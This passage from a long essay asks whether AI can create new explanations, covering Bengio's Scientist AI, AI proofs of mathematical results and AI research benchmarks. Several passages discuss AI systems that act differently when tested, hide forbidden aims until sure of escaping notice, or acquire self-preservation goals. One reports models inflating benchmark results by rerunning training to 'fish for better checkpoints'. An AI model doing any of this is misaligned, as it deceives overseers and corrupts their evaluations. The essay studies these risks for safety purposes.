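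But a remedy for this agent might not work on its successors. In the interview with Patel, Christiano says that better grading and fixes for models that cheat on their training tasks should help for the next few generations, but he doesn't think any single approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano already raised this concern in a 2016 essay, quoted in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026). He imagined researchers building general AI without any fundamentally new ideas, and warned that they might not learn anything that made it easier to align.

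Tests can also mislead developers. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said, in another of the Toronto lectures, that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Yudkowsky had earlier described how this could turn a smooth change in ability into an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an AI wants to do something forbidden but will try only if it is 99 per cent sure of escaping notice. As it gets better at hiding and its confidence rises from 90 to 95 to 98 per cent, it does nothing wrong, so its developers think it has learned to respect their rules. At 99.5 per cent, it acts. Developers can look for such a system by making it seem that it could break the rules unnoticed, but only while they can still fool it.

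Gradual progress in explaining would let reviewers practise. They could judge the theories each new model produced, wait for the evidence, and see whether they were accepting more wrong ones as the models improved. This would work only if the evidence arrived before the models changed too much. If a theory takes three years to test and developers release a new model every four months, reviewers will learn how well they judged a model that is nine generations old.

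## Bengio's view: an AI can explain without pursuing goals

An AI with no goals would have no reason to deceive its overseers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and answer questions without trying to make anything happen. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

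Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. Philanthropists gave LawZero $40 million to start with, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

### Intelligence without preferences

Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be intelligent and have strong wishes but lacks the affordances to act on them. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances, since it only outputs probabilities.

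Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. By this definition, a program that has learned only to give accurate probabilities has no preferences, and neither does a language model that has learned only to predict text. But such a model can imitate people who have goals, and developers usually train it further by rewarding it for results. Scientist AI therefore can't just be one of today's models restricted to answering questions.

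Bengio's proposed system would have two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and favours those that are short and fit the data. (Bode's rule is short, but it doesn't name a cause.) An inference engine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Neither part stores anything between questions, so the system has nowhere to keep a long-term plan.

### Two explanations for liver damage

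Suppose several patients in a drug trial develop liver damage, and all of them took pills from the same batch. Either the drug harms the liver or something contaminated the batch. The second theory takes longer to state because it adds a contaminant. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so if the second theory is two bits longer, the first starts at 80 per cent and the second at 20 per cent.

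If the drug is to blame, it is an odd coincidence that all the sick patients took the same batch. With made-up numbers for how odd, the calculation looks like this:

| | The drug harms the liver | The batch was contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the evidence if the theory is true | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| The two multiplied | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Probability given the evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 |
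| Risk to a patient who takes a clean batch | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The fourth row is the third divided by its total, 0.16. To find the risk from a clean batch, the inference engine weights each theory's answer by that theory's probability:

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0825, or about 8 per cent

A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this sort of overconfidence, because a model that uses only one good explanation scores as well as one that takes several into account.

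A real system couldn't list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. The network could learn from cases generated by the world model. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page, but a program that plays well needs a large network, which can learn from games generated using the rules. With more computing power, the network's answers should get closer to the correct average. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, and agents to become more dangerous. But as of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions.

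### Choosing experiments and checking other AIs

Scientist AI would suggest experiments by estimating how much each would reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true. Giving the suspect batch to more patients would be cruel, and it wouldn't help to decide between the theories, since both predict that the patients would fall ill. A chemical analysis would be better. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of finding a contaminant if the batch theory is true, and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a choice between two equally likely theories has one bit of uncertainty. Here the uncertainty starts at 0.81 bits, and the analysis would reduce it by 0.41 bits on average.

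Giving a clean batch to 20 volunteers would be even more informative. If the drug is harmful, about six of them should fall ill, and otherwise probably none. But the measure of information doesn't include liver damage to the volunteers, so Bengio and colleagues would also have Scientist AI estimate the harm from each proposed experiment. People would then decide which experiments to run.

The same estimate could act as a guardrail on other AI agents. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital pharmacy is about to give a patient pills from a clean batch, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. The hospital would block this action based on the averaged estimate of 8 per cent, but would allow it based on the single theory's 1 per cent. If the safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail can block actions that would break it on at least one plausible reading.

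Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise the agent could find a plan whose dangers the guardrail doesn't foresee. LawZero would therefore have to keep pace with the companies whose agents it hopes to check. In the short term, it plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails.

### Whether thinking is a kind of action

The liver calculation began with two theories that somebody had already thought of. If the world model never generates the contamination theory, the answer is 30 per cent, and the arithmetic doesn't show that a theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system with every theory people have proposed, but they admit that this doesn't guarantee finding a better one. Creating new explanations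 depends more on this search than on the averaging.

A thinker who can't try every possibility has to choose which ones to explore. One reviewer of Karnofsky's exchange with Soares argues that even mental work therefore takes agency. A thinker has to plan how to approach a problem, carry out the plan, and reconsider their methods when it fails. Le Verrier had to decide that the idea of an unseen planet justified a long calculation before he could know whether the planet existed. On this view, thoughts are actions, and a good thinker chooses the ones that seem likely to be useful.

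Wanting to solve a problem in one's head is a much narrower goal than wanting to change the world, but it can still lead to instrumental goals, such as getting more computers. The same problem arises with experiments. A system can pick the best test for tomorrow just by comparing the options, but one that plans ten years of research would benefit from a bigger laboratory and has a reason to avoid being switched off.

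LawZero has since partly conceded the point. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose putting "any required agency (e.g., for creative thought)" in separate program code that people can inspect. The part that estimates probabilities, now called the Predictor, would have no stake in the outcome and would check what the code produces. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, similarly describe a generator whose ideas a neutral estimator checks.

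This is a sensible design, but it weakens the original claim because it separates judging explanations from pursuing goals and leaves open whether inventing explanations can be separated too. A neutral judge can evaluate only the theories it receives. A generator with goals of its own could submit only true theories and still steer researchers by leaving out the ones that pointed elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues say that if a learned component chooses which tools to use, developers should define its success as making the Predictor more accurate, not as any effect on the world. That would help as long as nobody also rewards the component for something else.

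### Whether training for accuracy could produce hidden aims

For an AI rewarded for accuracy over many years, the best way to be accurate might be to make the world more predictable. To avoid this, LawZero would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never favour one version over another because of the effects of its answers.

Some predictions also make themselves true. Suppose depositors trust an AI's estimate of the chance that their bank will fail. If the estimate is 5 per cent, they stay calm, and if it is 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money. Either estimate would turn out about right, so an AI with a hidden aim could choose whichever served that aim. One remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 design, the separate code chooses between the answers by a stated rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. *Unbiased Canonical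 Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a fixed search procedure that would leave no discretion even in that choice.

A model that learns to continue human writing may also pick up people's aims, including self-preservation. LawZero would label most sentences in the training data as things that somebody said, and have the Predictor estimate separately whether they are true. This is meant to solve the problem of the guarded vault, where an AI might report what people would believe instead of what it knows. LawZero hopes that facts are usually the shortest explanation for what people say. If thousands of people write that a drug causes nausea, one fact about the drug explains all their statements.

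But a popular mistake can also explain thousands of statements, so the method should work best in subjects where measurements expose such mistakes, and worst where almost the only evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the vault problem, and they set out requirements for the labelling process but not a finished algorithm.

That leaves the possibility that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper's main theorem puts a limit on this:

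probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar overall error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and a disaster requires it to wrongly approve 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

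They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, R can be much larger. Suppose one Predictor in a million mistakenly believes that flattery never hurts anyone, and the chatbot does its damage through flattery. That Predictor would approve all 10,000 messages, so R would be at least one in a million, which is still small but vastly larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

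The 2025 paper also argues that a theory with a hidden agenda would start out less likely because it would take longer to describe. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. But the world model needs detailed theories of scheming people anyway to predict them, and reusing one might take very few extra bits.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones. This might show that an estimate of R was too low, but it couldn't show that the estimate was safe. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. The theorem makes that more plausible, but it depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on a full system.

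### Whether users would add the goals themselves

Even if LawZero succeeds, people may turn Scientist AI into an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI built as a tool tends to become an agent, because agents are more useful. A user would only have to ask Scientist AI what someone would do to achieve a certain goal, do it, report the result and ask again. This loop would have a goal and a memory, even though the AI inside it had neither. Bengio and colleagues describe the loop themselves, and would rely on guardrails and laws to prevent its misuse.

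Companies would face strong commercial pressure to build an agent. If a job has 50 steps and an AI needs a minute for each, an agent working without approval finishes in 50 minutes. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, the job takes more than nine hours. If an automatic check takes a minute per step instead, the job takes 100 minutes, and a company might accept that delay in return for safety.

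This is close to Bengio's own answer. Bengio and colleagues say that the system as a whole can search databases, run programs and act, provided the Predictor stays disinterested. If developers trained the Predictor itself on the results of its actions, the old danger would return. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio went further and said that the Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem published in July doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, so that claim needs a separate argument.

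Critics also think the proposal may come too late, because the leading companies' models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero can't build on an existing model, because it plans to train the Predictor from scratch to keep out the habits that language models learn from people. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components, so the system was still being built.

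Some of LawZero's experimental work concerns other companies' models. In one study LawZero lists, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) while the models read a particular sentence. The models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so the researchers suggest that models might be able to tell when they are being trained. That possibility is a reason to want an alternative to such models, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would work.

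### What a working system would show

If Scientist AI came up with a new theory that survived testing, and no part of the system had pursued goals in the world, this would show that an AI can explain without being an agent. It would also be a counterexample to Soares's view that original research requires dangerous goal-seeking. Deutsch would have to accept that something can explain without being a person, or deny that the system had explained anything, perhaps because it hadn't chosen its own problem.

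A system with a goal-directed generator and a neutral judge would be harder to interpret. Researchers could compare two versions of it, using only data from before a known discovery. One version's generator would plan its search, and the other's would draw candidate theories without a plan. If both made the discovery with the same amount of computing, planning would be unnecessary for invention. If only the planner made it, some agency would look necessary in practice, though perhaps only the narrow kind directed at the system's own thoughts.

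Failure to build Scientist AI would prove less than success, since LawZero might run out of money or time. But success wouldn't make other developers' models safe. Those developers already reward their models for getting results, so the models can acquire goals whether or not explaining requires any.

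## What AI proofs in mathematics show about explanation

In early 2025 people could still reasonably say that language models had explained nothing new. Cole Wyeth, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, said they had "never done anything important". He argued that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science, although they had memorised far more than any person could. The alignment researcher Abram Demski quoted him and asked for counterexamples. Demski had heard of a chemist who used a model's advice to get past a failed step and then couldn't find the idea anywhere online. Most of the examples readers offered were minor or hard to verify.

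Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had invented the conjecture for that purpose, and called the general standard "conceptual knowledge production". By December 2026, AI had settled hundreds of open questions in mathematics, but mathematicians still disagreed about whether it had produced any concepts.

One reader's reply to Wyeth is still convincing. Mathematicians often try five half-formed ideas, reject four, and notice a useful trick while the fifth is failing. If a model supplies the half-formed ideas, a person sifts them, and everyone credits the person, the model will seem to have no insight until it can do the whole job. An ability that grew gradually will then seem to have appeared suddenly.

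### Hard work, bridges and new theories

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes three ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, recorded when the hypothesis was still unproven. The AI might work harder than people can and produce a thousand pages of reasoning with no new theory. It might connect two fields that specialists had never linked. Or it might create a new theory, which he compares to building a mountain.

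Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any whole number n greater than 2. Its proof needed the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms, and a connection between them. Mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask whether they were connected.

Sanderson expects people to understand bridges most easily, because an expert who sees both ends can usually work out the rest. A new theory takes much longer to learn, and a proof by hard work may teach readers very little.

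The best-known result of May 2026 seems to be a bridge between known concepts. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If 10,000 points form a square grid with one unit between neighbours, there are 19,800 such pairs. With a fifth of a unit between neighbours, there are 56,248, because points can then also be one unit apart along slanting lines (3² + 4² = 5²). Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, no arrangement could do much better than a well-chosen grid. Physics World reports that OpenAI used AI to disprove this. Patel told Sanderson that mathematicians could follow the model's written reasoning, which related known concepts to each other in ordinary language.

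Earlier in the year, a language model had solved another of Erdős's problems, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People had tried to solve it for 60 years, starting from Erdős's framing. The model took a different approach, and its proof was less than a page long. Sanderson says that anyone who knew the subject could have continued the proof from a one-sentence description of the idea.

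Companies announce their successes but rarely their failures, so such examples may overstate what AI can do. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points to a more controlled test called First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved without ever posting the solutions online. Experts then graded four AI systems' answers for correctness and writing quality. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

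The next big result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September OpenAI released a proof that it can, reaching infinite speed in a finite time, if an outside force pushes the fluid in the right way. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. A bitter dispute over credit followed. Since people had already laid out a promising route, it is hard to say how much of the strategy was the AI's own.

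In October OpenAI released 377 more results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for how quickly. It predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. For a million, the error would be at most about 550.

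Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an illustrated guide that an AI model wrote at a Yale researcher's request, shows why this sum is related to primes. The sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, and its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine the errors in the prime count. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line.

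Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In August, Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new result on a related question, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the original request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Just before the announcement in November, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones. The famous problems AI solved earlier might just have happened to suit it, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades.

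Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude. The proof derives from an argument about an easier version of the problem, in which systems built from polynomials replace the whole numbers. André Weil proved that version in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary method. Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated zero. For example, 2 is a zero of (x − 2)³ three times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

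This method relies on differentiation, which detects repeated zeros, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided them to the right place to apply the combination. There they tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens like it.

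His timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result about determinants related to Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November. So the proof had a recent forerunner, though outsiders could hardly have recognised it as one.

Commentators disagree about who deserves the credit. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone and that a brilliant mathematician's instincts drove the work. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Both can be true, since Alpöge chose the problem and the setting, and Claude seems to have supplied many of the ideas that made the argument work there. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari says he doesn't know how much Alpöge owed to his skill with AI and how much to better models and more computing power, but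 suspects both helped.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Someone reading one line a second without sleep would take more than six months to finish it.

Checking it took a day. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, had listed four questions to ask about any such proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

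- Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one.

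Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million smaller definitions and results, and on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the proof in ordinary prose as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge first said he hadn't posted this version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that figure was a joke. He also said that most of the version was probably unnecessary.

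So mathematicians were certain the hypothesis was true but couldn't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

The first version was also very easy to vary, which is Deutsch's mark of a bad explanation. On 25 November a team at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of 76,000. The rewrite was less than 2 per cent as long as the original and proved exactly the same theorems.

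Buzzard's remark may not stay true for long, because explanations of the proof have started to appear. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three companies' AI models to write a 265-page guide. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 simpler statements without proving any of them outright. Another mathematician used Claude to draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

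### Short proofs and single examples

AI proofs vary widely in readability. Landymore describes OpenAI's releases as incomprehensible in much the same way as the Riemann proof. Yet the AI solution to Erdős's problem about sets of whole numbers took less than a page, and mathematicians could follow the reasoning behind the unit distance result.

Part of the difference is what a proof has to establish. One example can refute a general claim, so OpenAI could disprove Erdős's conjecture by finding arrangements of points that do better than his grids. Its proof about fluids likewise needs only one flow that breaks down. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, has to cover every nontrivial zero of the zeta function.

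Finding an example and proving that it works can both take great ingenuity. The example shows that something is possible, but mathematicians may then want a theory that explains when and why it happens.

### Whether AI has created a new theory

In March 2026 Tao thought a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October he said that AI still couldn't make headway on it and that something beyond current AI was needed. He expected people and AI together to make further progress around 2050. Zador recalls these predictions in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

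Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, worked with Claude to map five proofs written in Lean: the Riemann proof, OpenAI's proof on fluid flow, and three that people had found, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The map divides mathematics into 35 fields, and a program assigned each step of a proof to one of them, mostly using the names of files and results. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five. When one of its steps used another, the two came from different fields 29 per cent of the time, which was also the highest share.

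This supports the idea that the proof is a bridge, or many bridges. Tao was then badly wrong about the timing, but his second alternative may have been right. Zador himself compares Claude's approach to the brute force of the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched far more moves than a person could. Sanderson's categories overlap here, because finding a useful bridge among thousands of possible ones takes a lot of searching. Alpöge's account also includes months of guidance and a few well-chosen ideas, which sounds less like brute force.

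The map can't show whether the proof contains a new theory, because it assigns every step to one of 35 existing fields, even if the step belongs to a new one. The original proof also had a lot of unnecessary material, which may have made it look broader than it is. Running the same analysis on the compact edition would test this.

If an AI did create an important new concept, people might not notice for some time. Sanderson points out that a company could hardly announce that its model had come up with a really good definition, the way it can announce a disproved conjecture. He expects the first sign to be mathematicians starting to say that AI helps them decide what their field should study, as well as solve its problems. Alpöge believes the right concepts are still missing. In his view, any real difficulty in the proof is a sign that mathematicians have set up the subject badly.

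So far, AI proofs look more like Sanderson's hard work and bridges between fields than like new theories. They are enough to refute Wyeth's 2025 claim, since a new connection between fields can be a real insight. They are much weaker evidence that AI can do what Newton or Darwin did.

### Whether a proof has to give understanding

Some philosophers deny that the Riemann result is a full success even as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have to be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share the ideas in them. A proof traditionally lets people see for themselves that a theorem is true. They think an argument that only a computer can follow no longer does this.

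This is a fair complaint about missing understanding, but it is less convincing as a complaint about grounds for belief. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checks using programs that different people wrote, so they needn't trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Long before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs that hardly anyone had read in full, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to well over 10,000 journal pages.

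Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page manuscript appeared in which the mathematician Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Calegari, who disliked how newspapers turned this into a battle between humans and machines, tells his students that understanding is the goal.

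The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is useful even before anyone understands it. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis is true. Those theorems no longer depend on that assumption. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

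Another answer to De Toffoli and Duede is that understanding often comes later. Sanderson's example is forcing, a technique Paul Cohen invented in the 1960s to show that the standard axioms can't settle a famous question about infinite sets. Decades after Cohen's proof, the mathematician Timothy Chow still found forcing so hard to explain that he called it an "unsolved expository problem". Sanderson thinks it helps to know that an argument is correct before trying to understand it, because much of the work in mathematics goes into ideas that turn out to be wrong.

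Tao takes a position between these two. In his essay, published three months before the Riemann proof, he warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, having other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work, and making it part of the standard theory in its best form, which may not be its original one. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has checked it.

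Tao adds that AI's polished writing can make a proof harder to understand, because it often gives too much detail on trivial steps and too little on interesting ones. In proofs written by people, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. As a student, Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. AI systems also can't give much reliable information about how they found a proof, so readers can't learn from the false starts.

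The AI may already have the explanation. Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI would need to find the natural concepts for a problem to solve it, since people invent such concepts largely because they help. If so, Claude may have understood why the theorem is true before any person did, and the 17 million lines of code were just a poor way of explaining why. Sanderson used to think that AI would prove theorems and people would explain them, but he now suspects that whatever comes up with a good new idea will probably be good at explaining it too.

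Claude's suggestion about √X is some evidence for this. It was a guess about the shape of the whole argument, and would be hard to reach by trying small steps at random. Alpöge is the only witness to it, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The rewriting is more ambiguous evidence. To shorten a proof more than fiftyfold, a system has to know which parts matter, but some of the reduction may have come from removing repetition, which takes little insight.

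A better test is whether the idea solves problems it wasn't designed for. Deutsch calls this reach. Alpöge says the method easily extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a large family of functions related to zeta. Within ten days of his announcement, the company Axiom had extended it further, to families of number systems, though its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean. These extensions suggest that the 17 million lines contain a general idea, but they don't settle whether Claude grasped that idea as an explanation or only found an argument that happened to contain it. Researchers could ask a model to predict, before trying, which other problems the method will solve and where it will fail, and to give its reasons. If the predictions were right and the reasons held up, it would be hard to deny that the model understood the proof.

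## Whether AI forms new theories in science and AI research

Mathematicians could be sure that the AI proofs were right, but a theory about cells or gravity has to be tested by experiment or observation. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) separates difficult computations, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, from conceptual ideas, which other people can understand and build on once they are explained in words. As of June 2025, the commentary had identified no such idea from a language model.

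### Learning gravity from orbits

Newton's law of gravitation makes a good controlled test because researchers know what a model should find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits from millions of solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it a little extra training to output the force on a planet, which should have been easy if it had been using something like Newton's law to predict the orbits. But its force predictions were inaccurate, and the formula that best described them was physically meaningless and changed when a different sample of solar systems was used.

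In early 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on how researchers set up the training. They had a network predict positions as continuous numbers, and added noise so that it would learn to recover from small errors. When it could look back over a long stretch of orbit, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they let it see only the immediate past, it began to represent forces. Suppose a planet was at x₁ a moment ago and is at x₂ now. After another short interval t, it will be at about

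x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + a × t²

where a is its acceleration. A network that sees only x₁ and x₂ has to work out a, which depends on gravity. A network that sees most of the orbit can simply extend the curve. So an ordinary network can get from Kepler's kind of answer to Newton's, but the people who chose the restriction already knew Newton's answer.

### Hiding a discovery from the model

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Such a model would have far less text to learn from than today's models, and a modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. A more practical test is to use a discovery that people made after a current model finished training.

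*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind run by the research group Epoch AI. The hidden discovery was SDPO, a technique by which a language model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch asked each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but it slowed training, and the figure was 15 per cent for similar training times. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

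Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so a useless method can look effective.

Putting SDPO's idea into practice was a large part of the difficulty, so these results don't show that the models lacked only ideas. Newer models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper still couldn't match its score, and neither could Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. SDPO is also a published success, and most human researchers would probably fail to match it on the same budget.

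*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five published machine learning papers and withheld the method each one proposed. An agent based on the older GPT-5 had to invent its own method and beat the existing ones. It did so in 1 of 15 evaluations.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested only the planning. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature that stopped in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards a model for anticipating other researchers. An excellent proposal that nobody else had thought of would count as a miss, and such proposals matter most for this question.

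### Two results in biology and one in physics

The best-known biological case concerns pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same pieces had got into so many species. In experiments they hadn't yet published, they had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. In early 2025 they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Two days later, its top suggestion matched their answer.

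The experiments supported this explanation, but it went only slightly beyond the existing literature. In 2023 the same group had shown in a paper that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the AI had that paper. The new part was that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together. People had supplied the question, the background and the experiments.

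In October 2025 Google and Yale University announced that their AI model, C2S-Scale, had predicted a drug effect that biologists had not reported. The model was trained on data about which genes are active in individual cells. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. They had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without the signal, and it picked out silmitasertib. Biologists already knew that the enzyme this drug blocks affects the immune system. In laboratory cells, the drug did nothing on its own, but when it was combined with a low dose of the signal, the cells had about 50% more of the molecules that make them visible to the immune system.

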